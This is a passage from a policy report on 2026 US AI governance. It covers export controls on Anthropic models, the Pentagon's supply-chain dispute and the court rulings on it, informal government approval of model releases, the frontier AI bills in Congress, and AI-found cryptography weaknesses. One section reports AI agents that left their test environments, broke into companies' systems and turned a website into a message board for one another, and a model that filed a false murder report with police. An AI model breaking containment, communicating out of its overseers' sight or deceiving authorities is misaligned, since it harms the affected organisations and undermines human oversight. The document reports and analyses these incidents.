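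The comparison has limits. Object code sent abroad can still be an export, so the exclusion covers only sharing it with foreigners inside the United States. Distillation may also be a more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program. But distillation takes a great many prompts, and a lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract is not distilling it. The risk of distillation is a good reason to limit bulk querying and check who the heaviest users are, but not to treat every reply as an export.

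An exception for widely disseminated software, which the Harvard essay suggests might exempt the models from control, gives Anthropic a weaker argument than it seems to. The company could hardly claim both that it has published the model and that giving millions of people access to it releases nothing.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power to control remote use. But together with three opinions from BIS itself, it makes the department's position look weak.

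If BIS wants to control such models, Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category in the regulations for items not yet on the main list, as a more orderly method. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it there, and every developer could check whether its models had them. Publishing an entry would not settle whether access is an export, but BIS would no longer be making policy by private letter.

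### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes software for lawyers, nearly brought these questions before a judge. It sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, and it had built its development work around Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

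Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court has decided whether remote access to a model is an export, and Commerce can use the same theory again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. That threat makes the preview less voluntary than the order's text suggests.

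### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

A deemed export is treated as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are exempt. If two Canadian engineers worked in the same office, one with a green card and the other on a work visa, only the second would need a licence.

The legal doubts about remote access mostly don't apply to people who work directly with weights. Handing over weights is probably a release, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay. A court that would strike down a control on customers could therefore uphold it for an AI company's foreign staff, who may be best able to repair a faulty safeguard. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could stop them from fixing the problem that worried the government, and that a lasting one would make it hard for American companies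 to recruit abroad.

Under the terms of the June letters, Anthropic's foreign employees regained the right to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, even though Fable 5 was the version with more safeguards.

University scientists would face a similar problem with any model under such a control. The usual exemption for basic research covers results that scientists intend to publish, but not a visiting student's use of a company's confidential technology. A professor whose laboratory has members from six countries would have to get licences, split the group by nationality or choose another model. An open-weight Chinese model would be the obvious choice, since using it requires no American licence.

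Companies have the same incentive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls cost American companies revenue and drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. A restriction of less than three weeks won't have made many customers switch permanently, but it showed them that Washington could cut off their access on a Friday evening. European officials complained to Semafor about their dependence on such decisions.

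### The quarrel over surveillance and weapons

The supply-chain designation arose from a disagreement about contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department nevertheless granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

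In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was not much of a limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but refused to give a supplier a veto over the military.

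Hegseth's position on the veto is reasonable, and the department could have bought from another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Instead, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel its services on the grounds that they were essential to national security.

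Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and each was challenged in a different court.

### Two statutes and two rulings

10 U.S.C. 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, covers risk from "any person" and ends its list of acts with "otherwise manipulate". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the first designation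 before a trial judge in California.

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, and found that a company openly insisting on its contract terms was not acting covertly. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

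The government's own conduct hurt its case. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin struck down the designation but left the government free to end its contracts lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

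The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The central argument in Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion was that Anthropic had "manipulated" how Claude worked by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter under section 4713 (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

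The two rulings can coexist on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because the statutes use different words and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. They conflict directly on free speech, because Lin found retaliation for public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The judges also disagreed about fair process. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

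Katsas's worry about reliability is serious. A commander needs to know that a system will do what the military bought it for, and a model trained to refuse some requests could do so at a critical moment. But the two restrictions in dispute were contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or see directly how the department used Claude. In one case the government cited, the model that refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing a model before relying on it would address most of Katsas's concern without calling its maker a security threat.

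The majority's reading of "manipulate" also has no obvious limit, because any software company that can send an update, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, can change how its product works. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the word should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like sabotage, which the law lists beside it. Otherwise a contractor must accept the Defense Secretary's terms or risk being called a threat to national security. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, and it would still let the department stop buying Claude.

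Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court has not yet announced a decision.

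In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects the contractors' other business with Anthropic. The two are hard to separate in practice. A contractor whose accounting software runs on Claude may not know whether it is using Claude "as part of the performance" of a defence contract, and The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

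## Government approval of model releases and the bills to regulate it

On 26 June 2026, the day Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government had asked for this two weeks after using export controls against Anthropic, though no law or published rule required it. Critics on the left and right concluded that the "voluntary" scheme in President Trump's June order had become a licensing system. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would create a licensing system, or something close to one, in law.

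### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it started with trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media because the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

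The wait was short, at less than two weeks, but the order's 30-day limit didn't apply to it because OpenAI's trusted partners already had the model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that nobody had defined when the clock started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when time ran out. OpenAI was following a procedure that officials hadn't finished designing, since the departments responsible for the framework had until 1 August to write it.

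### The unpublished framework

The White House sent the leading developers a draft of the framework in July and asked for their comments, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House was also considering an independent watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early August an official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun.

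The White House has kept the text secret. More than two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who can read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

De Mooy adds that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published results on Chinese models in July, so any such instruction must have been narrow or short-lived. De Mooy proposes that the government publish each year how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, none of which would help a hacker.

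Outsiders can't check how the government has handled later releases, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. There is no public official record of whether the government previewed the model or asked for changes. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes it as much more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor, and reports that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, still treats approval before release as the administration's current approach.

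### AI agents outside their test environments

During the same summer, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. The agent that entered Hugging Face used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Lau and colleagues report that the agent also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

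Irwin describes another case, which Reuters revealed in September. In May, OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI executives had known for weeks without telling the public. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that some of the organisations the two companies' models broke into never noticed.

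These incidents are strong evidence that the danger was real, but weaker evidence for controlling releases. The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins happened during testing, so a rule that applied only from public release would have come too late. A government that wants to prevent such incidents needs to know how companies test models and use them internally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay on 12 September that all frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic planned to give its evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise. An evaluator in the building could ask whether a test network was really isolated, which an official who gets a finished model 30 days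 before release can't do.

### The September accord

Amodei's essay also called for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump rejected the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". But on 29 September he signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

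Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they aren't meant to enter
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both and makes sure the company fixes problems

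Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, so it is better aimed at incidents like those of the summer. But it is much easier to ignore. PYMNTS points out that it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. It also sets no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff replied that the industry has too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that spends months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies that want to be careful have reason to want a rule for everyone.

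Voluntary cooperation may also be legally risky. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could pass a law allowing such cooperation, but the accord suggests only that legislation may make sense "over time".

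### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, is a member.

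El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. But within a week, the group had told developers to report rogue-agent incidents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* links this instruction to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had waited more than two months to tell the police the report was false. A presidential task force can't create a legal duty to report by announcing one, though TRT Haber treats the instruction as binding.

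Scott Kupor, the group's vice chair, said officials were "not just going to sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government can still check compliance and take enforcement action under existing law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies will set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that their board committees will meet by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised a timetable for the technical controls by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

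Hashim and colleagues say the task force set the 31 December deadline, whereas the White House statement describes commitments by the companies. No statute penalises a company that misses the date. The deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company can meet it before any audit takes place.

### Did the framework become a licensing system?

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. In his account, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Several senators have written to the administration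 for information about the framework.

Conner worries about favouritism. Before an election, the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic one. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened. But a federal judge has found that the administration unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Under a secret framework, the public might never learn of similar treatment.

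The administration's defenders can point to the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI also showed officials its models, and the leading developers commented on the framework. The danger was serious enough that even critics accept some form of review. De Mooy calls review reasonable in principle, and Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. On the day Trump signed the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer made the opposite complaint, that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

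The disclaimer is a weak defence because it limits what that section of the order authorises, but didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later. OpenAI's consent isn't strong evidence either, since the company had just watched its main competitor lose two products. The danger is real, which is a good reason to review models but not to hide the rules of the review.

In law, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The United States has no such licensing system for AI model releases, because OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. In practice, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and launched broadly once officials agreed, so their agreement worked much like a licence for that model. There is too little public evidence to say the same of every later release.

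Handling the matter informally let officials and OpenAI settle it in less than two weeks, when a formal agency might have taken months. But OpenAI received a request instead of an order, so it had no decision to appeal. To fix this, De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, release by default when it ends, written reasons for any restriction and an appeal to another government authority.

### What a true licence would need

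De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create a mandatory licence unless it relies on a power that Congress has already granted. Ball and Frazier found that the Defense Production Act is poorly suited to this, and no court has accepted the Commerce Department's theory that remote access to a model is an export. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. Control over the release of every leading AI model would probably count as such a question, so a president who wanted a lasting licence would need a new statute.

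Even a statute could conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. The government would argue that it was regulating what a product does, as it does with medicines, and that hacking into a bank isn't speech. Developers would reply that a model is made of code and produces text. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that encryption source code was speech and struck down the requirement for a licence to export it. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before the court ruled again.

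Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read them to learn an idea. A licence requirement based only on a model's hacking ability would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. It would be much less likely to survive if officials used it to demand changes in what a model tells people about politics, which Conner fears they could do in secret.

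If courts did treat a release as speech, the procedure for blocking it would be very important. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case, and could hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a proposal with a similar procedure. Only the Commerce Department could act against a dangerous model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since its draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

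A court can strike down a government scheme even if it is called voluntary. In the 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the distributors were legally free to ignore the lists. A company that delayed a model release because the government threatened export controls could make a similar argument, but it would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

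### Five bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and the American AI Security Act from Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler.

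A dash in the table marks a point that WLRN's and MeriTalk's accounts of a bill leave open.

| Bill | Who is covered | Who regulates | Testing | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | A new under secretary of commerce | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers | Commerce could suspend or restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | July version: replaces the three states' frontier laws. Revised version: overrides only weaker laws |
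| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use | Commerce could block a release and issue emergency halts | States can go further |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release | States can go further |
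| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of advanced AI systems | — | — | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government would get authority to shut down rogue models | — |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful foundation models, under rules written by Commerce | Commerce and the NSA | NSA reviews before release and after major changes, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | — |

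The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fills two gaps in California's law. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies, and it counts loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face hack, which California's officials said didn't have to be reported, would very likely have qualified as such an incident.

Most of the bill's duties apply once a developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Outside assessment begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both tests, so, as in California, a start-up with no sales would be exempt. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law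 to cover a developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

The private assessors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a sensible question, but there is no agreed way to compare, for example, a possible new medicine with a small chance of a disaster. The bill gives assessors a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licence if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

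Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three broad bills. Its testing covers internal use, where many of this summer's problems began. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, and could forbid fully automated AI research by requiring "meaningful human oversight" of research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that under the bill, safety "never depends on a company's promise".

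Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. By the time regular testing began, open-weight models that anyone can download might have cyber abilities that only the leading companies' models have now.

Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would require a licence for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration already does. A published law would improve on a secret framework, but this one would also delay each release until it is approved, including releases nobody considers dangerous.

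The American AI Security Act handles delay better because it would give the NSA up to 60 days and let the developer release its model if the government didn't finish in time. Gottheimer wants government testers because private ones lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Unlike the June order's threshold, the bill's reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. But the bill would rely heavily on one intelligence agency, so a company that disagreed with the NSA would need somewhere to appeal.

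Congressman Ted Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A kill switch would be useful for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but any power to block an open-weight model has to be used before its weights are published.

A good law could combine parts of these bills. Government testers would use a published standard to examine the most capable models before companies used them widely, even internally. The review would have a firm deadline, after which the company could release the model unless officials convinced a judge to block it for longer. Most models would then go ahead without a licence.

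### Prospects in Congress

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate proposal to require developers to take reasonable precautions. The Commerce Department could demand proof and send its own auditors, and companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

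*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's original package would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. In an early letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The coalition also asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

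Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump suggested in September that existing law was enough and that he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so with 259 and 56 seats the Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, has one Republican sponsor.

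## AI-made findings in cryptography and the decision to publish

Rules on releasing models don't settle what a company should do when an unreleased model discovers something dangerous. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced that question with findings in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Anthropic published one set of results on 30 November, and both companies are withholding others.

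### What lattice systems protect

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a network that others can watch, and the browser must check that the bank is genuine. Computers have long done both with RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical time. Gongora's *Digital security* explains that in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that powerful, but the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

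Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. In 2024 NIST published two standards based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. The main drawback is size. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve.

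The underlying problem, called learning with errors, resembles school algebra. Someone picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations that use them, with a small random error added to each answer. Anyone could solve for the secret numbers if the answers were exact, but with the errors, no known method is fast enough once the list is long. Random equations take up a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA build theirs from blocks with a repeating pattern, which cryptographers call structured lattices. The pattern makes keys much smaller, but it might help an attacker.

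### Why the new attack doesn't break the standards

Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, summarises the algorithm's speed in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). When the number of blocks, k, is fixed, the running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each block. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial, because it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

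If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. A method that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. These figures show only how the number of steps grows, because they leave out constants and the effect of k, which are enormous at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

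Older attacks on the standards are also impractical, but they need vastly less computation than this one. The new attack overtakes them only as n grows. The standards keep n at 256 and increase k for higher security levels, which slows the new attack further. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

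The panel was independent of Anthropic but not entirely independent of the standards. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion, and anyone can check the papers because Anthropic published them with computer-checked proofs. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a verified proof establishes a theorem but not necessarily its consequences for security.

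The other three papers were reassuring about unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern and are less efficient. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen and its confidence in unstructured ones had risen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It published no calculations, so the public technical case comes mainly from CIRG. NIST reasoned that rapid progress in AI and quantum computing made it urgent to adopt the new standards, starting with high-risk systems, and to reconsider how long the old algorithms will last. It plans to retire those algorithms faster but has given no dates, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports. CIRG argues more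 specifically against waiting, because an organisation that paused would stay on RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

### The unpublished discoveries

The day before NIST's announcement, the NSA revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption already in use. It called these discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though the public can't tell how far off it is.

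On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, so CIRG's reassurance doesn't apply to them.

The companies told the US government "promptly", but they won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, also reported a briefing from AI companies. Nobody has published a full list of who knows about the discoveries.

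The agencies and the two labs have not named the affected algorithms either. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, said only that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, which is a sensible precaution but not official confirmation.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". No one has publicly cited a law that gives officials a veto. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies make the decision with the government's advice. Earlier in the year, the same government used two different legal powers against one of the companies.

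The two labs plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch key agreement in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to switch signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain aims to finish by 2035. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse called that timetable "sufficient" and said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. AI labs can update their systems faster than hospitals or power companies can, so the labs' earlier date doesn't prove that the public deadlines are too late. But these organizations have to plan without the evidence that led the labs to hurry.

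### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The US government has tried to restrain cryptographic research before. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison. In 1978 the office issued orders covering a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler invented by a group led by Carl Nicolai. The government withdrew both orders within months after protests. In 1987 it briefly imposed an order on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already described in public.

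Secrecy orders are poorly suited to a model's discovery. They apply only to patent applications, and a company doesn't need a patent to publish an attack or keep it secret. US patent law also requires a human inventor. And an American order can't keep secret what researchers abroad already know.

After the 1978 disputes, the NSA asked for a compromise. The Public Cryptography Study Group, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended in its 1981 report that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a five-member committee would advise when an author disagreed. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review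 would restrain research.

OpenAI and Anthropic's arrangement resembles this one, but there is no public sign of an outside committee to handle disagreements. The companies may also have less reason to resist a weak objection than a professor in 1981, who built a career by publishing. A company may gain little from publishing an attack, and it has customers, regulators and possible government contracts to consider. It could agree to unnecessary secrecy without anyone outside knowing there had been a disagreement.

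### Open research and the encryption cases

The directive NSDD-189 leaves federally funded fundamental research open unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it. It defines fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research. A company's private test of an unreleased model looks more like proprietary research, even if the result is pure mathematics, so the directive wouldn't protect the labs even if they took federal money.

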